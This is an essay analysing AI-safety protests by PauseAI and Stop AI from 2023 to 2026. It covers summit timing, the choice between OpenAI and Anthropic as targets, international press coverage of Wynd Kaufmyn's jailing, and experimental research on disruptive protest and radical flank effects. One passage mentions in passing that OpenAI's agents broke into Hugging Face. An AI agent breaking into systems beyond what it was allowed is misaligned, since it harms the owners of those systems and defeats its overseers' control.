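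French trade unions held a "counter-summit" in a theater less than a kilometer from the summit venue. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reported complaints about automation at the post office and the public employment service, but none about extinction. The unions could press a domestic employer on these complaints, whereas PauseAI needed dozens of governments to act together.

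The summit statement moved away from PauseAI's demands. Its one short paragraph on trust and safety mainly praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary promises made there (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity," according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

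Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement. Britain complained that it did too little on national security and global governance, which is a little like the London protesters' request. But in his Paris speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of whether a government wanted stronger safety rules.

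For the New Delhi summit of February 2026, PauseAI relied on a petition and a tool for emailing policymakers. There seems to have been no street protest over AI safety in the city. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) asks for mandatory independent safety evaluations, international oversight with real enforcement powers, and binding commitments. The email tool covered 13 countries, with Germany to follow, but not India, the United States or China. PauseAI told supporters that each action took about a minute. That makes it easy to take part, but an official learns less about how strongly someone feels from a quick email than from a day spent protesting.

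A protest unrelated to AI disrupted the New Delhi summit. Members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, marched shirtless through an exhibition hall holding T-shirts that attacked Prime Minister Narendra Modi and a trade deal with the United States, according to Rediff's *Youth Congress workers' shirtless protest disrupts AI Summit* (2026). Police arrested five of them, ThePrint reported.

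Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that leading AI companies also made two voluntary commitments, whereas PauseAI had asked for binding rules for companies.

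| Summit | Protests | Known turnout | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seven locations planned for October 21; Bletchley Park on November 1 | Unknown | An immediate, indefinite pause | Governments acknowledged catastrophic risk but agreed to no pause |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 13 countries | About 20 in London | A freeze until companies accept safety evaluations | Companies promised to stop if risks passed certain thresholds |
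| Paris, February 2025 | 18 places planned | Unknown; seven sign-ups for one London protest | Safety as the focus; work on treaties | One short paragraph on trust and safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Petition and emails | – | Mandatory evaluations and enforcement | Voluntary commitments only |

PauseAI demanded an immediate halt in 2023, but by 2026 it had moderated its demand to independent tests before companies deployed their most powerful models. The later demand is more realistic because a government could grant it by itself, but it would let companies keep building larger models as long as they passed the tests.

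### Bills and city hall

A vote on a bill should suit protesters better than a summit. The decision is binding, the date is public, and legislators have to face voters. But no major American bill has included a pause, so protesters who want one would have to rally for something much weaker.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging him to sign. Stop AI held two blockades that September while Newsom was deciding, but at OpenAI's offices rather than the governor's, and it was demanding a permanent ban. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. A year later, he signed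 SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Letters were also prominent in the 2025 fight over state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. As elected or appointed officials whose own powers were at stake, the attorneys general had an advantage over protesters. It is unclear how much street protest these three measures drew, because a small rally outside a capitol can leave few records.

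Stop AI turned to local politicians in June 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury had convicted over the 2025 blockade, told about 20 people outside San Francisco's City Hall that the group was shifting its attention from executives to legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. A judge had ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI, but she said the shift had begun before the order.

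Kaufmyn especially hoped to win over Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. She had met him when she taught at City College and he sat on its board, and he had once attended her divorce party. This connection may get her a meeting more easily than a rally of 20 people would. But she was speaking at a press conference about her sentence that wasn't timed to a vote, and the supervisors can't grant the international ban that Stop AI wants. The protesters who marched to City Hall in September did call for something the supervisors could vote on, a declaration of a local AI emergency.

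### Did the timing help?

The official texts from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris do not mention the protests, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, since governments seldom credit protesters in declarations. PauseAI's account of Bletchley is stronger evidence. The group has every reason to publicize its influence, yet it names no delegate it persuaded and mentions only that the summit followed its first protest.

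The results also did not improve as the protests spread. PauseAI and its allies planned protests in seven locations before the Bletchley summit and in 18 around the Paris summit, yet governments gave safety much less space in the Paris statement. More locations don't necessarily mean more people, and the protests might have prevented an even weaker text. A simpler explanation is that the host government set the agenda and France had different priorities from Britain.

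Summits did not reliably bring out large crowds either. The London march of February 28, 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit closed, drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. That was about 15 times the London turnout before the Seoul summit. PauseAI's alliance with Pull the Plug probably increased turnout more than the summit's timing did.

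The evidence that this timing improves press coverage is stronger, though still thin. A protest of about 20 people in London would not normally interest an American magazine, but TIME covered it as part of an international protest before a summit. New Scientist covered the one at Bletchley. KQED reported on the San Francisco protest of May 13, 2024, but OpenAI was announcing a new model the same day, so the summit may not have been the main reason for the coverage. Press interest also varies between summits. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found news coverage "a bit lower" at Seoul than at Bletchley. These few stories can't show how much attention a summit adds. Measuring that would require comparing the number of articles about protests of similar size on summit days and on ordinary days.

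## Choosing which company to target

Protesters against AI companies have mostly targeted OpenAI. Since September 2025 they have targeted Anthropic almost as often, even though many people in AI safety consider it the most cautious of the large developers.

### Protests by company

The table covers 25 protests at the offices of five frontier developers between May 2023 and early December 2026. A march counts once for each company on its route.

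| Company | Aimed at it alone | Marches that also went to others | Total | Since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are rough, because some protests left no record and a few entries are based on an organizer's announcement. They are also heavily affected by one small group, Stop AI, which together with its members accounts for half of the protests that targeted only OpenAI. Stop AI's co-founders concentrated on OpenAI after they split from PauseAI, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI focused less on companies at first. Its list of 14 protests in 2023 names a company for only three, one of which is Microsoft.

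Protesters choose different companies for different tactics. Stop AI has blockaded OpenAI four times and Anthropic once, while the hunger strikers all targeted Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A hunger strike works only if someone inside the company might respond, whereas protesters can block an entrance regardless of what the company thinks of them.

Protesters also react to what a company has just done. In March 2026 they rallied against OpenAI alone over its Pentagon contract, although Anthropic was reportedly still negotiating with the military, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Anthropic's share sale prompted three protests at the company in one week.

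Protesters could judge a company by how much it adds to the danger, how likely it is to give in, how easily they can reach its staff and the press, how much bad publicity would hurt it, and what its rivals would do if it gave in. These criteria often favor different companies. Companies are hard to compare even on danger alone. One of the Stop AI protesters in November thought Anthropic was closest to recursive self-improvement. Others could name OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, or Meta, which has released model weights it can't recall.

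OpenAI and Anthropic are convenient targets because their headquarters are in San Francisco, across the bay from Stop AI's base in Oakland. But Meta and xAI have also had offices in the city, so distance does not explain why protesters went to them so rarely.

### Research on how activists choose

The economist David Baron introduced the term "private politics" for pressure that activists put on companies directly, without going through legislatures, agencies or courts. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the company agrees (such as public praise), and a harm if it refuses (such as a boycott). A company that is open to pressure agrees only if

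cost of agreeing ≤ reward + harm.

Other companies refuse on principle. If p is the chance that a company is open to pressure, and the offer is good enough to persuade such a company, the activists' expected gain is

p × (value of the change − cost of the reward) − (1 − p) × cost of the harm.

The last term is included because activists must carry out their threat when a company refuses, or nobody will believe the next one. The best target is therefore a company that is easy to hurt, likely to agree, and able to make important changes cheaply. In the version that Baron and Diermeier solve, the gain rises with the square of how much activists value each unit of change and falls with the square of what each unit costs the company, so a company whose change matters twice as much but costs it twice as much is no better a target.

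In the model, a company would refuse to stop frontier research alone because it would lose too much by stopping. A few hundred marchers cannot threaten it with a loss nearly as large.

One of Baron and Diermeier's cases resembles the choice of Anthropic as a target. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) targeted Ford rather than General Motors in a climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to damage, while General Motors spread its sales over many. Ford's chairman was sympathetic to environmental causes, and the company had backed out of a pledge to raise the fuel economy of its SUVs by 25 percent. But RAN was not simply punishing the best performer, because Ford also had the worst average fuel economy of the American carmakers.

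Two studies tested which companies activists target. In one, the sociologist Tim Bartley and his colleague Curtis Child looked at 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies during the anti-sweatshop campaigns of 1993 to 2000. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) reports that activists tended to pick companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations. A company with all of these was "nearly guaranteed" to become a target. Activists could have credibly accused nearly all of the large companies of profiting from sweatshops, but they named only about a quarter of the 151. For example, they targeted Liz Claiborne but not Tultex, a struggling company with weak brands, even though Tultex used a dark and cramped factory in Mexico much like a nearby one that made jeans for Liz Claiborne.

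King and McDonnell (2015) studied data on corporate boycotts in *Good Firms, Good Targets*. They found that a company was more likely to face a boycott if it had a better reputation, or if it had announced more socially responsible activities in the previous six months. They suggest that a virtuous image makes bad behavior stand out, and that activists get more attention by attacking a company people admire.

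The two studies disagree about whether socially responsible companies are more likely to be targeted. Bartley and Child found that having a charitable foundation or a place in an ethical investment index made no clear difference once they accounted for size, branding and reputation. But they measured lasting ties to good causes, while King and McDonnell counted recent announcements. Activists may be more likely to target a company that has just publicized its good works than one that has quietly run a foundation for years. Both studies cover older American campaigns, mostly against companies that sold to consumers.

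*Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists prefer companies that have given in before, which are easy targets, and the most stubborn ones, which make people angry enough to join a campaign, so companies in between get the least attention. The researchers tested the idea on 300 large companies over 15 years.

OpenAI fits this research well, since ChatGPT is the best-known AI product and its users can cancel their subscriptions. Anthropic also fits, because it advertises its concern for safety. Meta doesn't fit the research. It is large and famous, and Zuckerberg's dismissal of AI "doom" ought to provoke protesters, but they have seldom targeted it. A company that draws few protests may still be under pressure, however. As Baron pointed out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), a company may change its policies early to avoid becoming a target.

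Reputational damage can be expensive. According to the Kellogg School of Management, a study by King of 133 boycotts found that about a quarter won a concession, and that in lasting boycotts the company's share price fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. The study included only boycotts that major newspapers had reported on, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower. Protesters could not have hurt Anthropic's share price before November 2026, when its shares began trading publicly.

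### Why the worse company can be the worse target

Suppose protesters must choose between two companies, A and B. A is fairly careful and B is reckless, so a change at B would do more good. The numbers below are invented, and the example leaves out rewards.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the change if it gives in | 60 | 100 |
| Chance that it gives in | 30% | 5% |
| Cost of the campaign if it refuses | 10 | 10 |
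| Expected gain | 11 | −4.5 |

For A, a 30 percent chance of gaining 60 is worth 18, and a 70 percent chance of losing 10 subtracts 7, so the expected value is 11. For B, a 5 percent chance of gaining 100 is worth 5, and a 95 percent chance of losing 10 subtracts 9.5, so the expected value is −4.5. A campaign against B would be a waste of effort, even though B is the more dangerous company. B would need about a 19 percent chance of giving in to be as good a target as A.

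This calculation leaves out the effect on B of A giving in. If A stops its research, some of its customers and researchers may move to B and make B more dangerous. If that adds 40 points of harm, A's concession is worth only 20, and the campaign has an expected gain of −1. In this example, targeting the careful company no longer makes sense once added harm at B cancels about 37 of the concession's 60 points.

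### The dispute over Anthropic

Guido Reichstadter targeted Anthropic with the fast he began in September 2025, a choice that seemed odd even to sympathetic observers. Michaël Trazzi, who soon began his own fast at DeepMind, agreed that at first glance it made more sense to protest outside the most reckless companies, but he gave several reasons for choosing Anthropic. He argued that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike, because Amodei had repeatedly said he was more open about the risks than any other lab head. Trazzi also thought that Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting, and that safety-minded employees had already influenced the company's position on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill.

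The meeting never happened, so Trazzi was at least too hopeful about Anthropic's leaders. He may have been right about its employees, who signed the July 2026 petition at a much higher rate than staff at OpenAI or Google.

Reichstadter's own argument was that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings. Wilkins noted that the company had just raised $13 billion, and that one of its co-founders expected AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. By the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.7 trillion, and protesters could no longer treat it as a small, careful company with a minor part in the AI race.

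Anthropic's participation may also make the race look respectable. An engineer choosing an employer or a senator weighing a bill may conclude that building these systems is acceptable if the people who warn about extinction are building them anyway. A protest at xAI would do little to challenge that reasoning.

The main objection to targeting the most cautious company is that it could help the others. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it might lose customers and researchers to less careful companies. Sharon Gilad raised a similar concern when she reviewed King and McDonnell's study for Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly reviews. She worried that responsible companies would attract pressure and improve further, while irresponsible ones would escape attention and have little reason to change.

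Baron and Diermeier's model adds two problems. First, a company gains nothing by improving early if activists will target it however much it improves. One group can promise to leave a well-behaved company alone, but it can't promise that other groups will. Second, companies may learn to look stubborn. If admitting the danger attracts hunger strikers, a chief executive who shares the protesters' fears has a reason to keep quiet about them.

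Protesters can fairly reply that Anthropic's caution has limits. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its safety policy, much as Ford had backed out of its fuel pledge, shortly before Trazzi (2026) announced the March protest in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*. They can also fairly reply that a company that gives in has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. After Citigroup accepted RAN's demands on lending to environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to call the next two banks on RAN's list and urge them to follow. Bank of America conceded immediately, and JP Morgan Chase did so after a year.

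Harsh protest may also help gentler groups. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a company, from cooperative ones, who offer it expertise. In an online experiment described in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, companies offered more to work with a cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do greater harm. A blockade outside Anthropic might therefore make the company more willing to talk to moderate critics, if the blockade hurts it enough.

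The conditional pause is the most direct reply, because it would apply equally to every company. Anthropic would stop only if its rivals did, so they would gain no advantage. The essay *You should come to the AI protest*, which urged people to join the July march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the companies' stated values were starting to align with the public's.

But this demand also weakens the case for starting with the company most likely to agree, because a joint pause needs every major developer. If xAI has only a 5 percent chance of ever joining, the chance of a joint pause cannot exceed 5 percent, however firmly Anthropic commits. Going to Anthropic first makes sense if its promise would make the others more willing to follow, as it could in an assurance game. If it wouldn't, protesters, who have stopped at xAI only once, are spending most of their effort on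 the companies that matter least to the outcome.

### Leaving companies for legislators

Some protesters have concluded that companies are the wrong target. No company can stop the AI race alone, but a law would bind every company, willing or not, so protesters would not have to guess which chief executive might yield. Stop AI announced in June 2026 that it was turning to legislators.

Many earlier activists turned from government to companies because, Baron and Diermeier write, their opponents could too easily block them in legislatures. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, took its case to car buyers after it failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained that lobbying government "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations." AI companies can lobby too, and a US law would not stop a developer in China.

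Protesters can combine the two approaches by targeting a company's lobbying, as the students did at OpenAI's Washington office. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who joined the November rally, said "the companies are the problem," IBTimes UK reported, but he still wanted Anthropic to lobby for a ban. A company can change what it lobbies for without waiting for its rivals, and it would give up far less than by halting its research.

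## How far the protests reached in the media

Of the four events compared here, Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing in August 2026 received news coverage in the most countries. The protests on Anthropic's first day of trading that November drew coverage from the most outlets, but many of those stories focused on money rather than extinction.

### Counting the coverage

| Event | Outlets found | Countries | Dates of coverage |
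|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blockade, February 2025 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | 3 | 2 | From day 3; outlets still mentioned it in June 2026 |
| Kaufmyn's jailing, August 2026 | 8 | 7 | August 14–18 |
| Anthropic's stock market debut, November 2026 | 13 | At least 4 | November 19–20 |

The 2026 counts come from four online searches for each event, while the 2025 counts come only from stories that turned up in searches on other subjects. The table therefore can't show that coverage grew between 2025 and 2026. All four counts are minimums, and the one for the hunger strikes is probably far too low.

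Each outlet counts once, however many stories it published. IBTimes UK ran two about Kaufmyn, *'Regain Your Humanity'* and *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. Africanews published one item in both English and French, with the French version titled *Anthropic : des militants réclament une régulation de l'IA à San Francisco* (2026).

The table leaves out aggregators, forums, advocacy groups and personal sites. Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message* repeats the opening of a Guardian story, and AInauten summarizes the same story. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, written on behalf of a human rights group, Khan (2026) condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) is harder to classify because it contains original reporting but appears on a photographer's own site.

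At least four of the eight outlets in the table that covered the jailing relied on other outlets' reporting, mostly The Guardian's. NDTV, in India, and Assodigitale's *Attivista anti-IA si consegna a San Francisco* (2026), in Italy, both cite The Guardian and misspell the researcher David Krueger's name as "Kreuger." Assodigitale's story also begins with a summary labeled as AI-generated. In November, by contrast, at least five outlets seem to have had someone at the protests.

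Retelling also introduces errors. UA.News, citing The Guardian, put the San Francisco crowd at about three dozen at 11 a.m. El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026), an Arabic report with many of the same details, puts it at about three times the New York crowd of 30, or roughly 90. One of the two outlets may have confused "three dozen" with "three times," or The Guardian may have changed its figure during the day.

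A fairer comparison would run the same query for all four dates in a database such as Media Cloud or GDELT, which index online news from many countries, and remove duplicate articles. The activists' own claims are too vague to help. Guido Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had gained worldwide attention but gave no figures. Gazetteer SF described the group's coverage in June 2026 as "scattered" and focused on its members' higher-profile protests, including the 2025 hunger strike.

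### What made a story travel

Kaufmyn's case suggests that being first helps attract coverage abroad. When a jury convicted her in June 2026, the stories came from American outlets, including CBS News, Gazetteer SF and Local News Matters (*Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). Two months later she went to jail for the same blockade, and outlets in Greece, India, Israel, Italy and Jordan reported it. At least seven of the eight outlets put the word "first" in a headline. For example, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) means "first in the world."

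Most headlines overstated the claim that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting AI. She was probably the first to serve a sentence, but Reichstadter had already been in jail in December 2025, as Particle.news reported in *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. The Guardian wrote that Kaufmyn was "believed" to be the first person jailed, but Al Bawaba's headline, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), dropped that qualification.

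A comparison to Rosa Parks also helped the story spread. Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk," and at least five of the eight outlets repeated some version of the comparison. LiFO's *Η πρώτη ακτιβίστρια κατά της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης που φυλακίζεται* (2026) used it in the summary under the headline. Kaufmyn played it down because her jail sentence was so short.

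But the news had also changed between June and August. The Hugging Face break-in and the employee petition had both come in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a pause. Editors may have been more interested in AI risk by then, so Kaufmyn being first may not fully explain the difference in coverage.

A hunger strike puts a person at risk, and reporters can update the count of days without food. Joe Wilkins of Futurism covered Reichstadter's fast on its third day, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*, and again on its ninth. Futurism was still referring to the "daring hunger strike" in March 2026. A sit-in that ends in an afternoon gives reporters less reason to come back. The February 2025 blockade returned to the news only because prosecutors took it to trial. Reporters who covered Kaufmyn's jailing internationally all had to explain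 what she had done, which gave the blockade an audience it had not had at the time.

Anthropic's share sale brought reporters to the protests. At least 12 of the 13 outlets mentioned the sale in their headlines. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) gave the share price and described the smiling executives at Nasdaq before turning to the demonstrators outside.

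The sale also affected which of the protesters' messages the media reported. Four of the 13 outlets covered only the New York protest, where activists talked mostly about pensions, billionaires and a possible bailout. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, reported the organizers' worry about retirement savings, as well as anger over the US military's use of Claude in Iran. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* relied heavily on statements from the organizers and their allies. The other nine outlets covered the San Francisco protests against recursive self-improvement, so at most nine should be counted as having reported the warning about extinction.

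### What the stories told their readers

The table below grades 12 stories on whether they reported what the protesters wanted, quoted an expert, and included the company's reply. Experts who took part in the protest count.

| Event | Stories graded | Gave the demand | Quoted an expert | Carried a company reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1: KTVU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 2: The San Francisco Standard, Wilkins | 2 | 1 | 0 |
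| August 2026 | 3: NDTV, IBTimes UK (two) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 6: KTVU, Africanews, IBTimes UK, UA.News, El Badil, Common Dreams | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

All 12 stories mentioned the demand, but some described it inaccurately. KTVU explained recursive self-improvement well, using Daniel Kokotajlo's description, but reported that protesters wanted more government regulation and left out Ban RSI's call for a global ban. Africanews mentioned the "Ban RSI" signs but summed up the demands as strict regulation, public accountability and human control, which most politicians could endorse without banning anything.

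Nearly all the experts were on the protesters' side. Stuart Russell had testified for Kaufmyn's defense, and Kokotajlo had spoken at the rally. Wilkins' story on the third day of Reichstadter's fast is the main exception. It reported that policy and technology scholars thought AGI was probably decades away and saw talk of a race as a way for companies to attract investors and military contracts. But Wilkins didn't name these scholars, and the expert he quoted, the cybersecurity researcher Kim Crawley, was worried about jobs. None of the 12 stories quoted a named expert who thought the fear of extinction was exaggerated.

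No story included a company's reply to the protesters. In 2025, KTVU reported that OpenAI had not commented, and The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had not responded publicly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* came closest, citing the safety warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. By not replying, a company avoids giving reporters a second story but leaves the protesters' account unchallenged.

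San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, was the official quoted most often in August. She said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end." The quote came from a press release her office had issued in June, but both IBTimes UK stories used it as if she were responding to the latest news.

### Do the stories fit the protest paradigm?

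Media researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for reporters' habit of covering the spectacle of a protest instead of its substance. Joseph Man Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee described it in a 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers. Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later set out its typical features. Reporters dwell on arrests and on how protesters look or behave, rely on police and other officials for facts, and portray protesters as out of step with the public. Michael Boyle, McLeod and Cory Armstrong later found that a group's tactics influenced its coverage more than its goals did. For a group protesting against AI companies, chaining doors may therefore affect coverage more than the group's goals do.

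KTVU's report on the chained door in February 2025 mentioned the arrests early on, but then gave the protesters' demand and quoted one protester's reason for it. It did not quote any police officers.

The two stories in The San Francisco Standard fit the paradigm better. Its 2025 article on the hunger strikes describes Reichstadter's last meal (chicken and pasta) and has a headline about talking to the strikers on FaceTime, although it also lists all three of his demands. Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI*, opens with Kaufmyn tailoring an old pair of jeans, buying coffee and doughnuts for her send-off and preparing for her birthday dinner. The personal detail comes before the substance, as the paradigm predicts, but it isn't hostile. It may even make Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, harder for readers to dismiss than an anonymous protester under arrest.

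Pho's story about the sit-in at Anthropic led with arrests in its headline and described police taking people away. But its first sentence came close to the protesters' argument, pointing out that Anthropic had invoked the end of the world on its way to a record share sale. The story quoted a police lieutenant only on what would happen to the people arrested.

Of the five, the Tom's Hardware article on Elliot Callender's fast is the closest to ridicule. Tom's Hardware calls him "gung-ho" and describes the fear of AGI as a doomsday scenario best left to the movies, but it also mocks AI executives. It still explains his demand, the objection that rivals would carry on, and his answer that countries need a treaty.

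In these five articles, the paradigm predicts personal detail well but hostility poorly. The articles are not a random sample, and several of the outlets that cover AI protests most often are skeptical of the industry. A larger sample would include more stories like the New York Post's, which mocked the protesters dressed as AI agents.

Headlines fit the paradigm more closely than the articles under them. Of the 12 November headlines, five mention arrests and three contain a demand or a slogan. In August, four of the eight outlets put Kaufmyn's age in a headline. Seven used the word "first" in theirs, and none of those headlines mentioned the global ban she wanted. This matters because many people who see a story on a phone or a social network never open it.

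### What the counts leave out

Counting outlets gives a newspaper with millions of readers the same weight as Focal News, a local site whose report was unsigned. Suppose 200,000 people read The Guardian's story about Kaufmyn, and 5,000 read each of the other seven outlets' stories. The Guardian would account for about 85 percent of the 235,000 readings, and removing four of the smaller outlets would halve the count of outlets but reduce readings by less than a tenth. These numbers are invented because the publishers hold the real ones. Some people would also have read more than one version.

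Kaufmyn told reporters that she wanted to "sound the alarm," and by that measure she did well, since people in at least seven countries could read about her. But those readers may have already agreed with her or decided that she deserved to go to jail, so the reach of the coverage doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. Users of Free Republic, a conservative American forum, reposted the openings of both Shugerman's and Pho's stories, so the news spread beyond readers of left-leaning sites. It is unclear from the reposts whether the people who saw them were alarmed about AI or amused by the protesters.

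Page views and reading times would show how many people opened a story and roughly how much of it they read, but not who they were or whether they changed their minds. To measure changes of mind, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and had not seen the coverage. If the aim is to change what Anthropic does, a story that 50 of its researchers discuss could matter more than one that 50,000 people outside the company skim.

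## How the public reacts to disruptive protest

Researchers have compared people who saw a disruptive protest with people who did not, mostly using protests about causes other than AI. They usually find that disruption makes people like the protesters less. They disagree on whether it also reduces support for the cause and whether it helps more moderate groups.

### Support for the protesters

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. The researchers described moderate and extreme protests to people and asked what they thought of the movement. They defined "extreme" protests as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald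 Trump. The six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020).

Whether participants already agreed with the protesters made little difference. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the research, gives the example of conservatives whose support for the anti-abortion movement fell after they read about activists blocking the entrance to a clinic. This scenario resembles a Stop AI blockade, although a patient who can't enter a clinic loses more than an engineer who has to work from home.

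The researchers think the loss of support starts with a moral judgment. People who saw a protest as immoral felt less emotional connection to the protesters, identified with them less and so supported them less. Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed these would win popular support.

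Later experiments confirm that people dislike disruptive protesters. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The disruptive protest could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

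### Support for moderate groups

An unpopular group may still help its more moderate allies. A radical group can raise or lower support for moderate groups, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one, the first on animal rights with 1,116 people and the second on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and demands varied between participants. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first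 group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it used moderate ones. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from about 69 to 73 out of 100.

Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A typical person who read about radical tactics was more supportive of the moderate group than about 56 percent of those who read about moderate tactics. If the tactics had made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent. The radical group also lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced its support by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

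Radical demands reduced support even more. Support was 1.93 points lower for a group that wanted to end all human use of animals than for one that wanted better conditions on farms. The radical demands did little to help the moderate group, and may even have weakened the benefit of radical tactics (see table).

| Gain for the moderate group when the other group used radical tactics | Other group's demands were moderate | Other group's demands were radical |
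|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Neither difference between the two columns was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. Stop AI belongs in the right-hand column because its tactics and demands are both radical.

The radical tactics in these experiments were also much harsher than Stop AI's. The fictional animal rights activists threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and the climate activists threw stones at employees' cars. Stop AI's doorway sit-ins may be too mild to make a PauseAI rally look moderate.

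Other experiments give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about two campaigns. In a British study of 485 people, about a university cutting back its sustainable catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In an American study of 455 people, about fracking, the only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for a moderate climate group.

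### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Participants in an experiment read about a radical group and a moderate one within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast unusually sharp. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, tested the flank effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4, just before the protests, and 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

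The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, the flank effect would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

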